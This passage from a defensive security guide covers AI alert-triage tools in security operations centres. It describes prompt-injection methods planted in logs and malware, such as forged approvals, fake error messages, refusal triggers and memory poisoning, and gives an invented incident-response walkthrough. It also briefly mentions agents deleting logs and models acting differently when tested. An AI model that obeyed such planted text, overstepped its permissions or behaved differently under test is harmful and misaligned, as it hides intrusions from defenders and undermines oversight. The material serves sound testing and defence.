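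Each agent also needs its own account, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from an employee's. No agent should be able to alter the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It illustrates the danger with an agent that installs updates. Someone asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

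### Which verdicts may the tool reach alone?

The tool can raise alerts on its own but needs a second check before closing a serious one. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a wrongly closed alert can hide an intruder for months. A person should make the check for the most serious alerts, while agreement from conventional detection may be enough for other serious ones.

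The organisation should define "serious" by facts that an outsider cannot write, such as which detection rule fired and which computer or account the alert concerns. If the model rates seriousness itself, planted text can lower the rating, and the alert then skips the second check.

The rule can take a lot of staff time. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, 5% are serious, and a person needs ten minutes to review each of those. The reviews take just over eight hours a day, or about one analyst's shift. But *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day. At 20,000 alerts, the same rule would require about 21 shifts a day, which few organisations could staff. A SOC of that size would have to define "serious" more narrowly. If it counted only 0.5% of alerts as serious, the reviews would take about two shifts, but more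 real attacks would then be judged by the model alone.

Fixed rules can save some of this time. If the company's own vulnerability scanner sets off the same alert every night, a rule can close that alert based on the scanner's internal address, and planted text cannot influence that rule.

Analysts should also review a random sample of the low-risk alerts the tool closes. Checking 2% of 950 closures means reviewing 19 alerts, which takes about three hours. The sample has only a 2% chance of including any particular missed attack, so it is mainly useful for finding errors the tool makes often. The SOC is more likely to catch a missed attack if it also checks closures in which a username or browser identifier contains ordinary sentences, since legitimate ones rarely do.

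Letting the tool raise alerts freely is also risky, because an attacker could plant text that makes it raise dozens of false ones. The queue should therefore keep newer alerts from pushing serious ones down the list.

### What if the tool gives no answer?

Refusals, errors and shortened outputs should go to a person and never count as clean, because some malware authors try to cause them. The software around the model needs a third result besides harmless and malicious, such as "not analysed", and should hold the file or keep the alert open when it gets that result.

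An incomplete analysis can look normal, so the software should record how much of each file the model received and compare that with the file's full length. It should also reject any answer that is missing a required field.

If a company's tool examines 300 files a day and fails to finish 4% of them, and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each failure, that adds three hours of work a day. The workload could be much higher if the model's safety rules often block security questions. A second model and a sandbox can gather more evidence before a person looks, but a clean verdict from the second model should not release the file. Otherwise an attacker could make the stricter model refuse and then only have to fool the other one.

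If the AI provider has an outage, every file becomes "not analysed" and the queue may overwhelm staff. The organisation should decide in advance which files it will release on conventional detection alone and which must wait. A sudden rise in refusals while the provider is working normally should trigger an alert.

### Does human approval help?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that look for software flaws, summarises research on how this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the system did not flag. Planted text can exploit both errors by getting an analyst to approve a harmful repair or to overlook an attack that the AI's summary left out.

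People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, according to research reviewed in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Analysts in many SOCs normally work under that kind of load. Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, is also a common reason for buying AI triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) surveys 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts and reducing fatigue. An approval step that sends analysts hundreds of requests a day could bring back the fatigue the tool was meant to reduce.

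*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Language models' fluent writing makes a wrong answer more believable, and true details can make a false diagnosis look well researched.

Much of this evidence comes from aviation and medicine, so it is uncertain how strongly it applies to SOC analysts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an experiment with 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work. The closest measurement is probably Anthropic's test of coding agents, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands.

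Human review works better when there is little to review. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security says its threat intelligence team has a person check every conclusion before it goes out. That is realistic for a team that publishes a limited number of reports. But an analyst who gets 200 approval requests in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other work.

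### What should the reviewer see?

The approval screen should show:

- the original record, with the words an outsider wrote clearly marked
- the source of each important claim, down to the field it came from
- any evidence the model failed to read
- what the proposed action would change, and how to undo it

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends agents that show where the key parts of their answers came from. But showing the source is not enough, because the source may be a field the attacker filled in.

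For example, when the response tool generates a request to block the retailer's own gateway, a reviewer can spot the problem in seconds if the screen traces the request to a browser identifier, but a polished paragraph about an attack would hide it.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Deciding first removes most of the time saving, so a SOC might require it only for its most serious alerts and a small sample of the others. The SOC could also use the sample to measure how often analysts and the tool disagree.

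A SOC can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally sending them a harmless test case with a wrong recommendation. If they approve most of these, managers should reduce the number of requests or remove the tool's permission to propose that action, rather than blame the analysts, which would leave the workload unchanged.

The operators should decide which actions need approval. The agencies warn against leaving this to the agent. One good reason is that planted text could cause the agent to classify a dangerous change as routine. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

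### How should a buyer test the tool?

The Australian Signals Directorate tells CISOs that vendors' claims and demonstrations are not enough, and that they should test tools in their own environment with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity. For AI triage, the malicious activity should include planted text of several kinds:

| Planted text | Where to put it | What counts as a failure |
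|---|---|---|
| Forged approval from a colleague | Username, email body | The tool closes or downgrades the alert |
| Cover story with a ticket number | Command or task description | The tool accepts the story without checking the ticket |
| Imitated end of the log, or a finished answer in the tool's own format | Web address, browser identifier | The summary omits the attack, or the tool copies the verdict |
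| False diagnosis with a harmful repair | Error report, failed web request | The tool recommends or makes the change |
| Forbidden subject or fake error message | Comment in a script, text in a program | The system treats the missing result as clean |
| Long filler | Start of a file | The tool presents a partial analysis as complete |
| Direct command to ignore instructions | Any of these | The tool obeys |

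Direct commands deserve only a small part of the test, because many models already resist them.

The testers should use past alerts, some known to be malicious and others known to be harmless. They should run each alert with and without the planted text to separate its effect from the tool's ordinary mistakes. They should send some of the text the way an attacker would, for example in a request to a test website, because pasting it into the prompt skips the logging software and the search that selects records. If the text fails, they should rewrite it and try again, as an attacker might.

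They should record how often the tool:

- closes a malicious alert
- leaves the attack out of a summary
- returns no usable answer
- proposes or takes a harmful action
- raises a harmless alert

The time analysts spend on each case also matters, since a tool may not be worth buying if they must check its output for twenty minutes to use it safely.

A short test proves little, because a tool that resists 60 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a failure. The attempts also need to vary substantially, because 60 slightly different versions of one forged approval are not independent.

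### Which results should block deployment?

A single action outside the tool's permitted list should block deployment. Ordinary code is supposed to make such an action impossible, so even one means the limit does not work. The same applies if the system counts even one refusal or partial analysis as a clean result, or closes a serious alert without the second check.

The tool will sometimes be wrong about low-risk alerts. A sensible limit is the error rate of the process it replaces, which the buyer can estimate by having analysts triage the same alerts without the tool. If the tool misses more attacks than the analysts do when alerts contain planted text, it can still help by raising the priority of alerts, but it should not close them. The agencies' guidance gives no pass mark, so these limits are a matter of judgement.

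The team should repeat the test after any change to the model, its prompt, the tools it can call or the data it reads. A fixed set of cases can run automatically overnight, and the team can run a fuller test when it adopts a new model. A newer model may not be safer in every respect, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.1's handling of claims of authorisation. The team needs a way to return to the previous version if the new one does worse.

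Even a good test result has limits. The agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current tests, and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Mixing some test cases into normal work makes them harder to detect, but the team must label them in its own records so nobody later mistakes them for real incidents.

### What should a buyer ask a vendor or MSP?

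The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for CISOs includes two long lists of questions for AI vendors. They cover automation bias, malicious input, low-confidence answers and whether the buyer can trace a recommendation back to its inputs. These questions are useful, but a vendor can answer many of them with general assurances. The following versions are harder to evade:

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
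|---|---|---|
| Which fields can outsiders write, and how do you handle them? | A list of fields, with marking or masking for each | "We tell the model to ignore instructions" |
| How often does planted text succeed in your tests? | A rate, with the kinds of text and number of attempts | "Our product stops prompt injection" |
| What happens when the model refuses or reads only part of a file? | The case stays open and goes to a person | No separate result for a failed analysis |
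| What can the tool close or change alone, and what enforces the limit? | A short list that ordinary code enforces | The limit exists only in the prompt |
| Can we see exactly what the model read for a past case? | Yes, with the prompt and model version | Only the final summary survives |
| Will you warn us before changing the model or prompt? | Yes, with time to test | Changes happen without notice |
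| Can we switch off the AI and keep the service? | Yes, and the vendor has tested this | The rest of the product stops working |

David C advises buyers to be wary of vendors who claim their product can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer those who understand how their product reduces the risk. Prompt instructions also offer little reassurance. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud business regard them as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, in which software blocks every action that the organisation has not expressly allowed.

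An MSP's clients should also ask whether one prompt ever contains several clients' data, whether the agent uses separate credentials for each client, and how many alerts the tool closed last month without a person reviewing them. They should ask whether the MSP would search every client's logs after finding planted text in one client's logs. The contract should include the important answers. It should also give the client permission to test the tool, because sending attack text to the MSP's live service without warning could cause a real emergency.

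### What can a small firm do?

A firm with twenty employees and no SOC cannot run hundreds of tests. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued advice on agents for small and medium businesses as well as larger ones. The advice includes continuous monitoring and regular red teaming, in which specialists attack the organisation's own systems, but few small firms could do this themselves.

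A small firm can still avoid the most dangerous arrangements. It should leave its security software's ordinary protections on, regardless of how an AI assistant classifies a file. It should not let an assistant that reads incoming email also send messages, change settings or make payments without approval. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review what they do.

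Employees can follow a simple version of the verdict rules. If the assistant marks an email as suspicious, they leave it alone and report it. Even when it marks an email as safe, they phone a number they already have to confirm any request for money or a change of bank details.

If the firm uses an MSP, the owner should ask what happens when the AI fails to analyse something, what the AI can change on its own, and whom to call at night. A vague answer to any of these is a good reason to look for another provider.

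### How does official guidance compare?

The agencies broadly agree that organisations should give agents narrow permissions, keep people in charge of high-impact actions and log what the AI does. According to the security company Darktrace, separate NCSC guidance adds that controls should match an agent's level of autonomy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft recommends that people review AI-generated estimates of an incident's scope and check them against ground truth. It also recommends monitoring the outside AI services that many defence tools call, and sharing AI findings with context and confidence scores. The scores need caution because a model misled by planted text can still produce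 a high score, as in the Wolf Solutions test.

The draft may still change. NIST is reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the US government's new term "Super Intelligence" for AI. Participants in a NIST workshop on the next draft said consistent terms were needed and suggested more specific guidance, including use cases.

Two widely used frameworks can help a security team identify risks and attacks, but they don't cover whether a model may close an alert. OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes lists of the main risks in AI applications and ranks prompt injection first for those built on language models. A team can use these lists to look for weaknesses in a design. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. A team can use it to choose attacks for a test or to describe an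 attack it has found.

The joint guidance cautions that both frameworks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. That criticism refers to OWASP's 2025 list for language models. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, which the guidance includes in its further reading.

The official advice is less consistent on how far a SOC should use AI. The joint guidance restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would exclude most SOC work, because logs are sensitive and missing an attack can be serious. Less than four weeks later, the Australian Signals Directorate, which co-wrote the guidance, described a SOC platform that uses AI to triage alerts as a good example. The two positions are compatible if the AI only sorts alerts for analysts, as it does in that example. Dave Chismon takes a middle position in the NCSC's *One does not simply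 defend agentically*, arguing that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do but can still do much with it.

The biggest gap concerns evidence that attackers write. The guidance for CISOs comes closest to addressing this. One of its recommendations is to add safeguards when AI systems take in logs and other evidence, but it doesn't specify any. Its SOC example describes growing confidence in the AI's ability to suppress false positives, but doesn't mention that attackers might want their activity to be dismissed as a false positive.

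Neither the joint guidance nor the guidance for CISOs discusses malware that carries text meant to make the model refuse, although FRUITSHELL's author had told AI models to skip the file more than a year earlier. The joint guidance does tell organisations to make agents stop and escalate when they are uncertain, and it covers attackers who overload an agent.

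## What should responders do when the AI tool itself may have been misled?

Responders should contain the intrusion first, then suspend the AI tool's ability to take actions and save a record of what it read and wrote. They should recheck its earlier verdicts using a method that planted text cannot influence, and remove its false conclusions from anywhere it will read them again. No major guide covers this whole procedure, but general incident response guidance covers most of the steps.

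### An invented incident

The incident in this section is invented. The retailer from the earlier examples is now one of an MSP's 40 clients. The MSP's AI triage tool can close alerts and disconnect computers for all of them.

On Tuesday at 16:20, an employee of the retailer opens an email attachment, which runs a script. The endpoint software flags the script as suspicious but does not block it, and the alert goes to the AI tool. The attacker has planted fake error messages like those in macOS.Gaslight near the top of the script, followed by a forged note in which the MSP's engineers approve the script as a printer update. The tool stops after reading a fifth of the file, describes it as an approved update and closes the alert.

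On Thursday at 09:40, a network rule detects the same laptop contacting an unfamiliar server every ten minutes. The rule only counts connections, so the planted text could not affect it. An analyst opens the new alert and notices the earlier alert that the AI tool closed on Tuesday.

### Which guidance applies?

The standard US guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025; NIST SP 800-61 revision 3). It covers all kinds of incidents but barely mentions AI.

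The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is closer to this case. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS Open, and covers attacks on AI systems in general, including prompt injection. But its sample playbook for prompt injection ends with alerting the SOC and logging the incident, and does not cover the possibility that the attacker has misled the SOC's own tool.

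CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) mainly covers how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents with the government and each other. It can help responders decide whom to tell, but it is not a technical guide to repairing a misled tool.

NIST and CoSAI do not appear to have replaced their documents in 2026. The latest revision on NIST's *Incident Response* page is from April 2025, and CoSAI still includes the original framework in a list of its research that runs to May 2026. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has published a framework for extending existing incident response to AI. The framework's summary focuses on harm to the business, such as bad management decisions and losses from automated transactions.

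### How can the analyst tell that something misled the tool?

The first sign that the AI tool may have been misled is that it classified the script as harmless, while the endpoint software flagged it as suspicious and the laptop is now behaving as if someone controls it remotely. The second is in the tool's log, which shows that it stopped after reading 4 of the script's 20 kilobytes. The third is in the script itself, which the analyst opens in a plain text viewer on an isolated machine. It contains messages telling an AI model that it has run out of memory, which a printer update has no reason to include.

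Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Security tools often disagree, models stop early during genuine outages, and some legitimate software contains instructions for AI coding assistants. Two signs in the same case are enough to treat the tool as suspect, because suspending it temporarily does much less harm than letting it close more alerts about real attacks.

The analyst should not ask the tool to explain its verdict, because it would read the same planted text again and might justify its mistake convincingly. CoSAI warns that attackers can also target the AI tools investigators use for forensic work, and recommends measures such as running those tools in isolated environments.

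Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring security tools for signs of tampering, failure or compromise. For an AI triage tool, an MSP could set up an automatic alert for whenever another control flags a machine on which the tool recently closed a case.

### Contain the laptop first

The attacker may still be using the laptop, so the analyst disconnects it from the network by hand before investigating the tool. Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders always be able to choose containment actions themselves, even where containment is automated.

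CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. That is sensible for the AI tool, because a reset could destroy its records, but waiting for a full copy of the laptop would give the attacker more time. Disconnecting the laptop and leaving it switched on cuts off the attacker and keeps most of the evidence, including the contents of its memory.

### Suspend the tool's power to act

The MSP next removes the tool's permission to close alerts, disconnect computers or change settings for any of the 40 clients. It changes the permissions on the accounts the tool uses rather than adding an instruction to the prompt, which planted text might override. It also stops the tool from adding to case notes and its own memory, so that the tool cannot spread the error.

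All 40 clients are affected because they share the tool, and the attacker may have sent similar files to others. The tool could also do damage by acting too readily. Promptfoo's *Agent Over-Trigger Containment* summarises research in which planted content caused incident response agents to take unwarranted containment steps. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may do better, but it is safer to test them before an incident than during one.

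Detection must keep running, so the endpoint software, network rules and SIEM continue as normal, and the AI tool can still move alerts up the queue. Switching the tool off completely would leave analysts without its help when they have the most work.

The extra work can be considerable. Suppose the tool normally closes 500 alerts a day, and fixed rules can safely close 350 of them. If an analyst needs five minutes for each of the other 150, that adds 12.5 hours of work a day. The MSP should plan in advance how to staff those hours, or managers will be tempted to restore the tool's permissions too early.

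### What evidence should the MSP save?

An ordinary investigation would save the script and an image of the laptop. This one also needs a record of what the AI tool read and did:

| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The original script and its hash | Shows exactly what the attacker sent |
| The full prompt, including any records the tool retrieved | Shows whether the planted text reached the model, and what else it read |
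| Model version and settings | Lets the MSP repeat the test on the same system |
| The model's raw output | Shows whether the model or the software around it made the mistake |
| Every tool call, with its details and result | Shows what the tool changed or sent elsewhere |
| A copy of the tool's memory and knowledge base | Preserves false conclusions before the MSP removes them |
| The tool's permissions on Tuesday | Shows what the attacker could have reached |

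The MSP cannot recreate the output later by running the model again. CoSAI explains that a model generally won't give exactly the same answer twice, even with the same input and instructions. The model's version may also change, so the MSP should ask the vendor on the first day to keep its records and, if possible, the version that produced the output.

Many organisations may not have kept this evidence. A responder writing about Agentjacking on the Zerberos blog guesses that most have no log of what their coding agents read before acting. The guess is plausible because ordinary security logs record commands and logins but not prompts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies deploying agents keep audit logs to support investigations where appropriate.

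Storing every prompt costs money and may mean keeping personal data. CoSAI accepts that resources are limited and advises organisations to set retention periods when they design the system. An MSP could keep full records of closed alerts for at least as long as it thinks an intruder could go unnoticed, and delete records of routine summaries sooner.

Nelson and colleagues recommend restricting access to incident records and preserving their integrity and provenance. Here, the MSP should also keep the script away from other AI tools. If an analyst pastes the planted text into a support ticket, an AI assistant that summarises tickets may read it. The ticket should instead describe the text and link to a restricted copy.

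### Did the planted text cause the mistake?

The tool might have closed the alert even without the planted text. To find out, the MSP runs the script through an isolated copy of the tool 20 times, then removes the planted text from the script and runs it another 20 times. The copy has no working credentials and cannot reach any client.

Suppose the tool closes the alert in 13 runs with the planted text and in one run without it. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the text probably caused Tuesday's mistake. If the tool had closed the alert about as often in both tests, the problem would be how the tool judges scripts more generally, and the MSP would need to recheck many more verdicts.

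A single run in each condition would prove little. The MSP shouldn't wait for this test before protecting clients, because the evidence of an intrusion is already strong.

### Which old verdicts need checking?

The MSP starts with files that contain the same words. It then checks cases where the tool stopped early or relied on a claim of approval. Finally, it checks every script the tool has closed on its own since the MSP introduced the current model and prompt, starting with those on the most important systems.

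Responders need this wider search because the retailer's laptop may be only the first infection anyone noticed. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who look only at the known targets can underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere indefinitely.

The second check must not have the same weakness as the first. Another language model may accept the same forged approval, so the MSP should rely on up-to-date antivirus engines, a sandbox, records of what each computer did after the file arrived, and people.

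Repeating an old scan takes little effort and can produce a different result. VirusTotal's static engines all missed Gaslight at first, but Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* reports that 29 security vendors detected a sample by the time of the report.

AI agents that collect forensic evidence need particular care. Nakajima noted in a Black Hat talk that forensic tools often have elevated privileges. The agent in that study was connected to Velociraptor, which collects evidence from computers across a network. Using a similar agent to recheck the verdicts could expose far more systems to the same planted text.

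Suppose the AI tool closed 600 scripts in the past 30 days. Conventional checks find nothing wrong with 540 and leave 60 for analysts, who need 15 minutes for each. That is 15 hours of work, which two people can finish in a day.

The search for the planted words finds two more copies, both in emails that a filter had blocked. The wider check finds an infected computer at a law firm, another of the MSP's clients. The script there contains no planted text, so a search for the words could not have found it.

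### Replace the credentials the tool could reach

The Zerberos post advises treating everything in the agent's context as something an attacker could reach. The MSP should treat any passwords, keys and access tokens that the tool could read or use the same way, including a key that controls endpoint software for all 40 clients.

The tool's log shows no attempt to misuse that key. The MSP replaces it anyway, because the log may be incomplete and a stolen key works until someone cancels it. CoSAI's recovery steps also include replacing keys and tokens.

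The MSP should first close off the attacker's access, or the attacker may capture the new credentials too. It should then replace the most powerful credentials first and cancel active sessions, because a new password does not always end an existing login. Replacing every client's key at once could interrupt protection, so the MSP should confirm that each client's endpoint software reconnects.

If the tool could read files but not send data out or run commands, theft is much less likely. The MSP could then replace its less powerful credentials over several days. The laptop's user needs new passwords immediately in either case, because the attacker had access to the laptop for about 41 hours.

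### Remove the false conclusions

The law firm's infection began with a note that the tool had saved after Tuesday's mistake. The note listed a printer update with a particular file name as approved by the MSP's engineers. On Wednesday the attacker sent the law firm a script with the same name. The tool retrieved the note, treated it as an earlier finding and closed the alert.

Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI memory in other settings. CoSAI describes MINJA, an attack in which someone with only ordinary user access gets an agent to store malicious reasoning. The agent later retrieves that reasoning when another user asks a question. In one example, false reasoning about a patient led a medical agent to give an incorrect rationale for treatment.

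False conclusions can end up in several places:

- the retailer's case notes and monthly report
- the tool's memory and its knowledge base of past cases
- rules that automatically ignore the file or the server it contacts
- examples that the MSP or its vendor uses to train the model

Searching for the attacker's words will miss many of these, because the model may have rewritten them. The MSP should instead trace everything that came from Tuesday's case, using its case number and the records of what the tool retrieved later. If those links don't exist, the safest option is to restore the memory from a copy made before Tuesday and add back only conclusions that someone has checked. The older copy needs checking too, in case an earlier attack affected it.

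The MSP should correct the case notes that people read without erasing the original text, because investigators, insurers and regulators may need to know what the MSP believed on Tuesday and when it found the mistake. The AI tool should read only the corrected version. If the tool searches past cases through an index, the MSP must also rebuild the index, or the tool may still find the uncorrected text.

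### Use the planted text to find other attacks

Defenders can also search for the planted text. YARA is a free tool that looks for patterns in files. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or sequences of bytes and specifies which combinations count as a match. The MSP could write a rule that matches any script containing an unusual phrase from the forged note, or several of the fake error messages together.

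The MSP can then run the rule on all 40 clients' files and email attachments, and search their SIEM logs for the same phrases. According to CoSAI, automated response playbooks can include YARA commands. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may be able to use one customer's incident to protect the others, but that its contracts may restrict what it can share. A rule containing only the attacker's words reveals little about the retailer.

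Searching for exact phrases can help because attackers copy one another, as at least four did with FRUITSHELL's comment. But an attacker can reword the text in seconds. A hash is even easier to evade, yet SentinelLABS found that Apple's rule for Gaslight matched only a hash.

Broader rules catch more variations but also more harmless files, including security research and instructions for coding assistants. If the MSP scans 2 million files and the rule wrongly matches one in 100,000, analysts will have 20 false alarms to review, so they should test each rule on ordinary files first. Even a broad rule for text about AI would miss GuardBreaker's question about nuclear weapons.

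Compression and encryption can also hide planted text from a search of stored files. But the model has to receive the text in readable form, so the MSP should also run the rule on whatever the tool is about to send to the model. If the rule matches, the tool should withhold the file from the model and send it to a person. SentinelLABS advises developers of AI triage tools to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model.

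### Who needs to know, and when?

The MSP should phone the retailer on Thursday morning, as soon as it has disconnected the laptop, and phone the law firm when it finds the second infection. It should tell each client which computer is affected, what the attacker may have reached and what the client should do next. Waiting until it can explain exactly how the text fooled the tool would only delay these calls.

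On the same day, the MSP should tell its other 38 clients that it has suspended automatic closures and is rechecking old verdicts. This may alarm some clients who turn out to be unaffected. But clients may have seen signs of trouble themselves, and they can't make sensible decisions if they think the tool is working normally. The message should not identify the retailer or the law firm.

The MSP should record when it first suspected an incident, because legal reporting deadlines may run from that point. Nelson and colleagues advise following established procedures for what to report, to whom and when. The MSP's lawyers can check its reporting plan against each client's contract and location. The first report should separate what the MSP knows from what the AI tool concluded, because some of those conclusions may be false.

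The tool's vendor also needs the evidence, because its other customers may be exposed to the same attack. CoSAI recommends disclosing AI vulnerabilities responsibly to providers and removing personal data before sharing incident reports more widely. An MSP could share its YARA rule through an industry group or CISA's voluntary arrangements. The MSP should restrict access to the full planted text, because publishing it would give other attackers a tested example.

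### When can the tool return to service?

The tool should not regain its permissions until the MSP has fixed the cause and tested the repair. Nelson and colleagues recommend the same for any restored system. Here the MSP changes its setup so that an unfinished analysis keeps the alert open, the tool must check claims of approval against a record that outsiders cannot edit, and one client's case notes cannot affect verdicts for another client.

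The MSP then replays Tuesday's alert with the original script. The repair might work only against that wording, so someone who did not work on the repair should also write new versions with different cover stories, error messages and file names. The test should also include ordinary malicious and harmless files, in case the repair has made the tool worse at its normal work.

In a second test, the MSP assumes that the model will be fooled again. It replaces the model's answer with a false "harmless" verdict and checks whether the surrounding software still keeps a serious alert open. It also replaces the answer with a request for a forbidden action and checks whether the software blocks it. These tests are more reassuring than a good score from the model because they don't depend on guessing the attacker's next wording.

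CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and management approval at important stages. The MSP could let the tool make recommendations for a week without closing any alerts, then let it close low-risk alerts for five clients while analysts check a large sample. If the tool fails the replay test, the MSP should keep Thursday's restrictions.
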